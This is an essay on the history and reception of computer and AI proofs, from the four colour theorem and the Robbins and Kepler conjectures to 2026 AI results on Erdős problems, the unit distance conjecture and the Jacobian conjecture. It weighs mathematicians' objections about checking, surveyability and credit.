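*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976 by extending Kempe's method. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries, and four colours would be enough for every smaller map. A configuration, meaning a small cluster of countries, is reducible if every four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the cluster, perhaps after some colours swap places. The smallest five-colour map cannot contain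 a reducible configuration, because we could remove the cluster, colour the remaining countries with four colours and then put the cluster back. To prove the theorem, it is therefore enough to find a list of reducible configurations that is unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one of them.

Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, invented a way to show that a list is unavoidable. Each country with *k* neighbours gets a charge of 6 − *k*. If three countries meet at every corner, which is the only case that matters, a formula of Euler's makes the charges add up to 12. Suppose every country on a map has at least five neighbours, and no country with five touches another with five or six. Each country with five neighbours then gives a fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour, which takes its own charge from 1 to 0. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1. At most three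 of its neighbours can give it charge, because no two countries with five neighbours touch, so it ends at −2/5 or less. Larger countries end lower still. No country then has a positive charge, but the total is still 12, so no such map can exist.

This example needs one rule for moving charge. Appel and Haken needed 487, and they worked through about 10,000 cases by hand.

Appel and Haken used the computer mainly to check that the configurations were reducible. George Birkhoff had checked one by hand in 1913, a cluster of four countries surrounded by a ring of six. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend directly to the cluster and the other 15 do so after some colours are swapped. A ring of fourteen, the largest that Appel and Haken used, has 199,291. They estimated that checking a difficult configuration by hand would take one person five years of forty-hour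 weeks. Their computers checked some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours, and the published list had 1,482.

Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto that August. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, expected a great ovation but heard only polite applause. Mathematician after mathematician told him they were uneasy about the computer, and many suggested, or perhaps hoped, that the printouts contained an error. One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He took the proof to be correct, and complained that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent one, since somebody had already settled the problem by "totally inappropriate means".

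Others welcomed the proof. Bill Tutte, a leading expert on graphs, had written two years earlier that the method seemed very unlikely to work. When it did, he wrote a poem celebrating it, comparing Haken to the slayer of a sea monster.

It was reasonable to worry that the proof was wrong. Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes in 700 pages of working, though most were typing errors. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found another that took Haken two weeks to repair. But when Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check the proof in the 1990s, they worried most about the part that people had done by hand. They gave up checking after a week and wrote their own proof, with 633 configurations and 32 rules. They used a computer for both parts because they thought it was more reliable than a person.

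People who believed the proof complained that it explained nothing. The mathematician Ian Stewart said the answer appeared as "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof gives no reason why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations should exist. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy had little to do with doubt and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". The complaint was not invented to disparage a machine, since G. H. Hardy had written in 1940 that there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics, and Appel himself agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer.

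### Tymoczko's argument

The remaining complaint was that nobody could check the proof without a computer, and Appel and Haken conceded this in a 1977 article for general readers. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians accept a proof because they can survey it. Nobody can survey the whole of the four colour proof, because one of its lemmas rests on the computer's results. According to Tymoczko, we believe the lemma because we have evidence that the program was right and the machine was working, the kind of evidence a physicist has for the result of an experiment. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has let experiment into mathematics and changed what "proof" means.

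He illustrated this with a story about Mars, where a genius called Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way. Simon then starts announcing results with proofs too long to write out. The other Martians trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" has the same form. We may have better grounds for trusting the computer, but they are still grounds for trusting a source and have nothing to do with maps.

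Wittgenstein used surveyability to separate proofs from experiments decades before Tymoczko applied it to computer proofs. *Proofs versus experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) connects Tymoczko's standard with Wittgenstein's earlier use.

One reply to Tymoczko was that ordinary proofs depend on the same kind of evidence. Someone who checks a long proof trusts their memory, their notes and the referees of every paper it cites. Ted Swart, who had been working on the four colour problem himself, added that people, unlike computers, get tired, and their attention wanders. Another reply was that Tymoczko had confused two questions: whether something is a proof and whether we can take it in. On this view, a proof too long for us to take in is still a proof, and the experimental evidence is only our reason to believe that we have one.

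The second reply seems right about what a proof is. The first is right about how we come to know theorems, but it supports Tymoczko more than its defenders wanted, since it implies that mathematicians rely on his kind of evidence throughout mathematics. It does show that surveyability was already a problem for proofs made without computers. In 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple proved that four colours are enough for any map of up to 40 countries, and their proof had so many special cases that they left the full details in a library at Yale. The mathematician E. B. Davies, quoted in Wadler's *Two articles on formal computer proof* (2005), compared the four colour proof with the classification of finite simple groups, which many mathematicians had divided among themselves. Anyone who rejects a machine proof only because no single person can follow it must also reject that classification.

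### Gonthier's formal proof

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to use the computer more. His *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) proposed running a program once and proving that if it outputs "yes", the theorem is true. A proof checker could then check that proof.

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, did roughly this in 2005 with Coq, a proof checker that works much like Lean. Gonthier (2008), in *Formal Proof*, explains that rerunning the same code is weak evidence because it cannot reveal the most common kind of computer error, a mistake by the programmer. He started in 2000 by verifying part of the program that Robertson's group had used. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do. The only way to be sure was to formalize the whole theorem, so that a reader would need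 to check only the statement that four colours suffice and the definitions behind it.

Some configurations involve about 20 million cases, far too many to write out. Gonthier instead proved a general lemma that a configuration is reducible if his checking program returns "true" for it. Coq then ran the program inside the proof.

This settled the question of correctness, including the part about moving charge that had worried Robertson's group. It answered Tymoczko only in part, because a person can study the proof that the checking program works but not the millions of cases it goes through. We still trust a machine, though now it is a general-purpose checker that many people have tested on other proofs. Gonthier says our confidence in the checker is empirical.

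Formal checking also helped a little with explanation. Gonthier had to spell out every step, which led him to some new mathematics, including a new way to define when a map lies flat in the plane. He suggests that formalizing a proof "compels us to understand why a proof works". That may be true for the person formalizing it, but Stewart's question about the coincidence still has no answer. Robin Thomas, one of Robertson's three colleagues, had called the theorem "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), and the formal proof follows the same plan as his group's proof.

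### The Robbins conjecture

In July 1991 The New York Times published an article called "Computers Still Can't Do Beautiful Mathematics". Fan Chung, who edited the Journal of Graph Theory, had received a computer proof about the smallest party that must include either eight people who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The answer is 28, and finding it took about 100 trillion calculations. The article criticised the method for not showing why the answer was 28 and for being unable to solve other similar problems. Chung accepted the paper but told the Times, "If it is a computer-assisted proof, it is a minus." Referees find such proofs harder to check, which would be a fair reason to count it against them. But Chung decided not to ask for the program, so fear of errors can't have been her only reason.

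Larry Wos, a mathematician at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, sent the Times a rebuttal, which he says the newspaper never acknowledged (Wos 1993, *In response*). He argued that the article had overlooked programs that reason in logical steps, whose proofs a mathematician can read alone in an office. Five years later his colleague William McCune had an excellent example of such a proof.

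The Robbins conjecture is about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that all its laws follow from three equations. Two of them say that you can put the terms of a sum in any order and group them in any way, as in ordinary addition. The third is:

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

The third equation holds in ordinary logic, where + means "or" and *n* means "not". If *x* is true, then "*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not *y*" are both true, so their negations are both false, and the outermost *n* makes the whole expression true. If *x* is false, one of those negations is true, so the whole expression is false. The hard part was to show that anything obeying the three equations obeys all the other laws too. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on this problem and gave it to his students, but none of them could solve it.

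In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved by hand, with hints from computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements *C* and *D* with *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). McCune's program EQP ("equational prover") proved that such a pair exists. Starting from the Robbins equations and the assumption that there is no such pair, it derived new equations by substituting equals for equals, discarding any that grew too long, until it reached a contradiction. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune 1996) reports that the successful search ended on 10 October 1996 after about eight days and used 30 megabytes of memory.

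"Proofs found by programs are always questionable," McCune wrote. He therefore used the result to guide a second program to a fully detailed proof, which a third, very simple program checked. People could also check EQP's proof, because it was only fifteen lines long. Beeson says in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that this is why nobody repeated the four colour dispute about whether such a proof was acceptable. Understanding the proof took more work, and a later paper, *The Robbins problem*, introduced a new notation for Boolean algebra to help people fill in the steps and follow them.

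The Times changed its tone on 10 December with the front-page headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". According to the story, the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Wos told Obermiller (1997), who profiled him for The University of Chicago Magazine, that the proof was a far bigger deal than beating chess masters. He added that other mathematicians had become defensive, because people don't want to think a machine can do something they can't.

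The proof was short, checked and readable, so critics had to find other objections. Burkhead (1996), in *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post from the day of the Times story, accepted that this was not a toy problem but placed it on the fringe of mathematics. He added that the program had not thought of the conjecture itself, and that proving a theorem in complex analysis would be something else. Robbins had indeed supplied the conjecture, but Tarski's students had also got it from someone else, and nobody would have held that against them. The remark about complex analysis set a harder test on the day the machine passed this one. AI has since passed the harder test too, because the Riemann hypothesis is a question in complex analysis. Six days later Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, reposted his old thoughts on chess and mathematics with the comment "Nothing new needs to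 be said".

Some people also wondered whether mathematicians had really tried to prove the conjecture. According to Beeson, these discussions were short-lived, because Tarski had tried and none of the critics could find a proof either.

Interest faded anyway, probably because the theorem had few uses. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* says it had a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. Mathematicians also lose interest in theorems proved by people when those have few uses, so losing interest in this one was not a case of discounting a computer's achievement.

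### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. Hales followed a strategy of László Fejes Tóth, who had also suggested using computers. The written part of the proof reduces the problem to a finite number of arrangements around a single ball. Computer programs listed the patterns that a denser packing might contain, showed that none of them is dense enough, and proved the many inequalities about volumes and angles that the argument needs.

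Annals of Mathematics, one of the most respected journals in the field, gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it completely, and that they had run out of energy to continue. They had no specific error to point to, but they could not survey the proof and so could not remove the last doubt. The full proof did not appear until 2006.

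Hales responded in January 2003 by announcing Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally, which was completed in August 2014. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), Hales and his colleagues say that a computer can check the main argument, apart from the three large computations, in about five hours. The formal proof removed the doubt that the referees could not, except on one small point. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had set the goal of doing everything in a single proof checker, but the finished proof combines two, HOL Light and Isabelle, so somebody has to make sure that the results proved in one are exactly those assumed in the other.

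Nobody can follow the whole proof any better than the referees could, and it still depends on ruling out a long list of cases. The formal proof therefore ended the argument over whether the Kepler proof was correct, as Gonthier's had for the four colour theorem, but the complaints about surveying and explaining the proof are as valid as they were in 1998. The distinction between checking a proof and understanding it also matters for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people have so far found unreadable.

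### Where the ideas came from

These proofs give little evidence about whether a machine can be original, because people supplied the strategy every time. The plan for the four colour theorem came from Kempe, Birkhoff and Heesch, and Haken worked out how to finish it. Appel and Haken did recall that in early experiments the computer combined the tricks they had given it into strategies cleverer than their own, and that "it began to teach us things". But they carried out the final version of that part of the work by hand.

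EQP has a better claim to imagination, since it found a step that people had missed for sixty years. But Winker had shown which step to look for, and McCune steered the search. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune as saying that it was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program many times, looked at the output and adjusted the settings. It was therefore fair to tell anyone who credited these programs with a mathematician's imagination that "it was only computation", but that was no reason to think less of the theorems.

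Even the programs' supporters expected this division of labour to last. Wos wrote in his rebuttal to the Times that a reasoning program was no replacement for a mathematician and never would be. Beeson wrote in the early 2000s that the day when a computer would answer a famous open question with a five-hundred-page proof was "not imminent". AI systems began to settle famous open questions more than twenty years later.

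## Erdős problems and the Jacobian conjecture, October 2025 to July 2026

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered small cash prizes for many of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

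Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil deleted the post. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying "this is embarrassing".

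This was a fair correction. Mathematicians credit a theorem to whoever proved it first, and a person who looked up ten old proofs would not get credit for them either. But some critics went too far. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references. It was Weil who claimed that the solutions were new, while his colleague Mark Sellke had accurately said that the problems were "listed as open".

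The same mistake happened again at Christmas, when Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 by itself. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. On 4 January 2026 the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier.

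Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who followed these attempts closely, said the model had solved Problem 728 "more or less autonomously". When GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 281 later that month, he called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far, because the model's proof was rather different from earlier proofs that might have influenced it. He also warned that people publish successes and not failures. The Decoder reported that one or two per cent of the attempts in a new database on Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

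In January, the objection "it is not new" was often correct. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. Tao treats novelty as a matter of degree, and Epoch AI quotes him on "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". In the most contaminated cases, the model has seen the answer in training and reproduces it.

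By spring some people had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Bloom thought this was badly wrong, and on 16 April he published a list of ten that were neither trivial nor neglected. On 20 May OpenAI announced a solution to one of them.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

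You can do better by choosing a longer distance in the grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1. Every point has twelve grid points at distance 5 from it, four along its row and column and eight that are 3 away in one direction and 4 in the other. For some distances, there are many more.

| Distance in the grid | Steps of that length | Pairs among *n* points, ignoring the edges |
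|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2*n* |
| 5 | 12 | 6*n* |
| √325, about 18 | 24 | 12*n* |
| √5525, about 74 | 48 | 24*n* |

Longer steps need a bigger grid, or too many of them lead off the edge. With the best step length, the number of pairs is about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The extra term shrinks to zero as *n* grows, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs is less than *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. For nearly eighty years most experts agreed with him.

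On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. It proved that there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that, for arbitrarily large *n*, some arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be 0.014114. With that value, and ignoring a constant factor, the new arrangements do not reach 12 pairs per point until *n* has 77 digits.

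The proof starts from the grid, where each point represents a complex number *a* + *bi*, with *a* and *b* whole numbers. To step from one point to another, you add a complex number, and the step has length 1 if that number has absolute value 1, as 3/5 + (4/5)*i* does. Erdős found more and more steps of length 1 by staying in this number system and using more primes.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system, using a sequence of systems in which each number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one. It looked for steps that have length 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each point projects the lattice into the plane, and the steps still have length 1. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the result a flattened "shadow" of a higher-dimensional grid.

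If each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by at most 100 and the number of pairs by at least 110, then *f* coordinates give at most 100^*f* points and at least 110^*f* pairs. The exponent is then at least log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02, however large *f* becomes, while in the ordinary grid it falls towards 1. The actual figures are far less convenient, but the argument works for the same reason. The hard part was finding number systems with enough steps of length 1, and number theorists already knew how to build suitable ones for other purposes.

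### What the mathematicians thought of it

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine of them published a shorter version with their opinions, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to Annals of Mathematics, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt said it was the first result an AI had produced by itself that he found exciting for its own sake. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to build a counterexample and failed, would have accepted it for any journal. (He announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, so his opinion may count for a little less.)

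The proof has also passed formal checks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two results from earlier papers and proves everything else.

In the paper, Gowers recalls mishearing the news on a video call and thinking the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, "which came as a big relief". He then asked himself whether the relief made sense. He could imagine a computer trying lots of things and getting lucky with a counterexample, whereas a proof would have needed a major new idea. But he added that he was not saying the model had merely got lucky.

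Bloom was also a little less impressed when he heard that it was a counterexample. Four days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch (2026) similarly wrote in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* that a counterexample seemed less impressive than a proof.

Whether that is fair depends on what they were measuring. A disproof solves the problem as fully as a proof would, and this was the standard beforehand, since Erdős offered $500 for either. Nobody could have proved the conjecture, because it is false. "Counterexample" is also a slightly misleading word here. The conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so one arrangement of a million points would not have disproved it. The model had to prove something about infinitely many arrangements.

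The objection works better as a measure of what mathematicians learned. Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly solved a related problem, about how few different distances *n* points can have, and introduced new tools that solved many others. Bloom says the unit distance result brings no powerful new geometric tools, and he would presumably have said the same if a person had found it. The result did have consequences, since Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, which said that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products.

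The other common response, that the ideas were already known, is largely true. The number systems came from others' published work, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related work. She was applying an old rule that applies to every author, and her complaint reduces the model's credit for the ideas it used.

The proof may still have been hard to find. Bloom says that a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to change the number system, and know enough of a technical branch of number theory to finish the proof. Sawin adds that even someone who tried changing the number system would probably have given up, because replacing the grid with a single fixed, richer system gives exactly the bound that Erdős had in 1946. The choice of system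 doesn't appear to matter until you let the number of coordinates grow.

Wood believed that a group with the same expertise could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent reading the model's, if somebody had asked them to look for one. She may be right, but she also said that nobody had any particular reason to ask. Tsimerman warned that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious".

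Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" might count as one bit, or more if almost everyone believes the conjecture. He guessed that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short list and that Guth and Katz's needs a longer one. This is a fair way to discount a machine's proof, because the same measure works for proofs by people. But Gowers also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems whose difficulty nobody could easily downplay afterwards.

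### Reading the fine print

Gary Marcus responded the day after the announcement in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026). He called the result "clearly impressive" and advised his readers to "always read the fine print". Most of the post's detailed analysis came from an email by the computer scientist Cal Newport, which Marcus reprinted.

Newport wrote that professional mathematicians had identified the counterexample inside a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewritten the key parts as a proof. If so, they would deserve some of the credit for finding it. But Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Bloom says the original proof was completely valid.

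Newport also compared the model to the software that lets architects design more daring buildings but is not itself a better architect. The comparison fits a mathematician who uses AI to carry out a plan, but it fits this case badly because the prompt gave the model no plan and only asked it to settle the conjecture one way or the other.

Finally, Newport argued that OpenAI works on mathematics because language models are good at it. He thought a model with more general ability would be making businesses a lot of money instead. This is a reasonable point for investors to consider, but it has no bearing on the conjecture.

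Wood raised the most important caveat, that a single success doesn't show how often AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the one it solved. Mathematicians don't publish their failures either, but judging how reliable these AI systems are requires counting the systems' failures.

Gasarch described two possible futures. In one, the result would be "a rare occurrence", because another interesting problem that a counterexample could settle using existing mathematics might not come up for a while. A result from July counts against this suggestion, since it was a proof and not a counterexample. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a fifty-year-old question about networks, on 10 July.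 The model had been told to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and it finished in one hour.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Nine days later, during the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false" on X. He thanked Akhil Mathew, a University of Chicago mathematician, for asking about it, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working during the match.

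The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it, so the reverse map is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or squashes space near each point. You calculate it from the rates at which each output changes with each input. In the example, those rates are 1 and 2*y* for the first output and 0 and 1 for the second, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 everywhere. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't fold or crush space near any point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it, which would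 mean that the original map never sends two different points to the same place.

With one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. Alpöge's map has three variables, and its three outputs are:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). You can check this by hand. At the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the last is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer, because you have to expand it and check that every term except −2 cancels, but a computer algebra program can do that. The mathematician Baez (2026) wrote the next day that "a bunch of us have done it by now". On the same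 day Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle.

The counterexample is therefore like a certificate in NP, quick to check and hard to find. Three polynomials of these degrees can have 239 coefficients in total. If each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹¹⁴ maps to try, and the actual coefficients go up to 12. A sensible search would rule out most of these maps in advance, but somebody would have to know which ones to rule out. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found the map.

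Nobody seems to have found the counterexample in earlier literature, and a known counterexample would have settled the conjecture. Arno van den Essen wrote a book about polynomial maps in 2000, when the conjecture was 61 years old. After a colleague sent him Alpöge's map, he published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), which is good evidence for Tsimerman's warning about hindsight.

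The remaining objection was that the result was "only a counterexample". Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, said that finding one was not nearly as big a deal as proving the conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. This is an odd comparison, because the conjecture is false for three or more variables and so could not have been proved there. The two-variable case is still open. Blumberg also gave a better reason for discounting the result. He imagined Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that says only "Cancer can be cured", and said people had cared about the conjecture because they thought that solving it would teach them something.

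Mathew made a similar point more gently. Two days after the announcement, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted him telling Fortune, "One can check out that it's correct, but it would be nice to be ..." Ian Stewart had the same kind of complaint about the four colour theorem, and neither of them doubted the result. The complaint would apply equally to a human who posted three polynomials without explanation.

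Mathematicians worked out much of the explanation within days. On 20 July a researcher named Gallagher published an infinite family of similar maps. Tao posted his account on the 21st, and David Speyer explained the geometry on the 23rd. According to Gao's (2026) summary of Speyer's explanation in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. A point can lie on several tangent lines of the same curve, so the map can reach it several times. Gao used this idea to build counterexamples in every dimension above two. People supplied most of the explanation, but they did so after the AI gave them a counterexample, which mathematicians had lacked for 87 years.

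### Would open problems stay hard?

Around the middle of 2025, the philosophers Dean and Naibo had given a more principled reason to expect that machines would struggle. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, starts from the problem of deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every statement. Even in weak systems where an algorithm exists, some short statements need impossibly long proofs. Dean and Naibo concluded that settling important open questions would remain hard, whatever happened in AI.

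The theorems are correct, but they are about all statements at once, and mathematicians only want to settle a few. Also, if the theorems ruled out a machine proof of a particular conjecture, they would rule out a human proof too, and people had been proving conjectures all along. Dean and Naibo saw the first difficulty and said that enough successes on the questions people care about might make their argument obsolete.

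They also made a more specific observation, which held up better. Machines had succeeded by something like brute force, and on statements of the form "there is a number with this property", where the property is easy to check. They contrasted these with P ≠ NP, which has the form "for every X, there is a Y", since it means that every fast algorithm gives the wrong answer on some input.

The Jacobian counterexample is a statement of the easy kind, so critics who said the problem suited a machine could cite a standard already in print. But the conjecture was on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, and Dean and Naibo had used such lists to decide which questions were significant. The unit distance result fits their pattern less well. Once δ is fixed, the claim is that for every number there is a larger *n* with enough pairs. This has the same form as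 P ≠ NP, and no search through examples could have established it.

### Theorems as a proxy

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thought the important question was what theorems are for. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published in spring 2026 before either conjecture was settled, he argued that mathematicians' real product had always been understanding, and that the profession rewarded theorems because they are easier to judge. This worked well for people, who could hardly solve a big problem without inventing good concepts along the way, but AI might produce theorems without the concepts.

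Bessis admits that this "sounds like an all-too-convenient excuse", so he points to earlier statements of the view. William Thurston wrote in 2011 that progress in mathematics is better measured by changes in how we think than by the truths we discover, and Bessis had quoted him in a book written five years before the essay. Bessis also applies the standard to himself. He is best known for solving a classical conjecture, but he calls the part of him that solved it a "social parasite" of the part that had found the right definitions, which he considers the better mathematician.

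The profession as a whole has a weaker case, because mathematicians may have agreed with Thurston in private, but they gave jobs and medals to people who proved hard theorems. If a department has hired that way for decades and starts saying that only understanding counts just after a machine proves something, outsiders are entitled to be suspicious.

Bessis had also considered the objection "it is not new". He calls the unused connections between existing papers the Overhang, and he expected AI to be very good at finding them because a mathematician reads only a tiny fraction of the literature. The unit distance proof fits this description closely. But he does not treat such discoveries as cheating. The idea he was proudest of turned out to be essentially the same as a construction in a different branch of mathematics, and he still regards finding this out as the high point of his career.

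Bessis worried most about proofs that nobody can read. The two famous results that followed did not have this problem, since nine mathematicians fitted a complete unit distance proof into a few pages and anyone can check the Jacobian map. In his scenario, a laboratory spends billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produces a Lean proof two million lines long. Mathematicians object that it is unintelligible, that it cost decades of research budgets, and that people invented the question and every concept in it. Bessis considered the last objection "profound and valid", but he doubted that anyone would listen to it from people who looked like sore losers, so he urged mathematicians to start making it before they had lost.

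## Disputes over credit for Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. A week earlier, on 1 September, Lance Fortnow had asked Bill Gasarch why he had not blogged about the ten open problems that OpenAI had solved in August. Gasarch said that if he posted every time AI solved an open problem, he would never post about anything else, so he would wait for a Millennium Prize Problem. Both said that might not be for a while.

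Gasarch's *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), the post that reports this conversation, also grades his own predictions. In May he had suggested that successes like the unit distance result would be rare. He now wrote that this "did not age well", as ten more solutions had followed within three months. He no longer discounted the unit distance result for being a counterexample, since that distinction "may be an illusion", or for using known mathematics, since he suspected that 99% of all theorems do. He published the conversation only after OpenAI's announcement, but his May post was already public.

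### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. If the fluid has constant density and nobody can compress it, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point and moment, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The term (*u*·∇)*u* describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in a small region, while the viscosity term spreads it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup.

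A single number can blow up in the same way. If a speed *v* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *v*², then after time *t* it is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. If friction changes the rate to *v*² − *v*, a speed that starts at ½ falls toward zero, but one that starts at 2 still becomes infinite, at about *t* = 0.69. In a fluid, growth and friction act at every point at once, and nobody knew whether viscosity always prevented blow-up.

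The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one would solve it. Statement A is that, with no outside force, the motion of a fluid filling all of space stays smooth forever. Statement C is that some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown of smoothness. B and D are the same two claims for a fluid whose motion repeats at regular intervals in every direction. A and C could both be true, because C allows an outside force and A does not.

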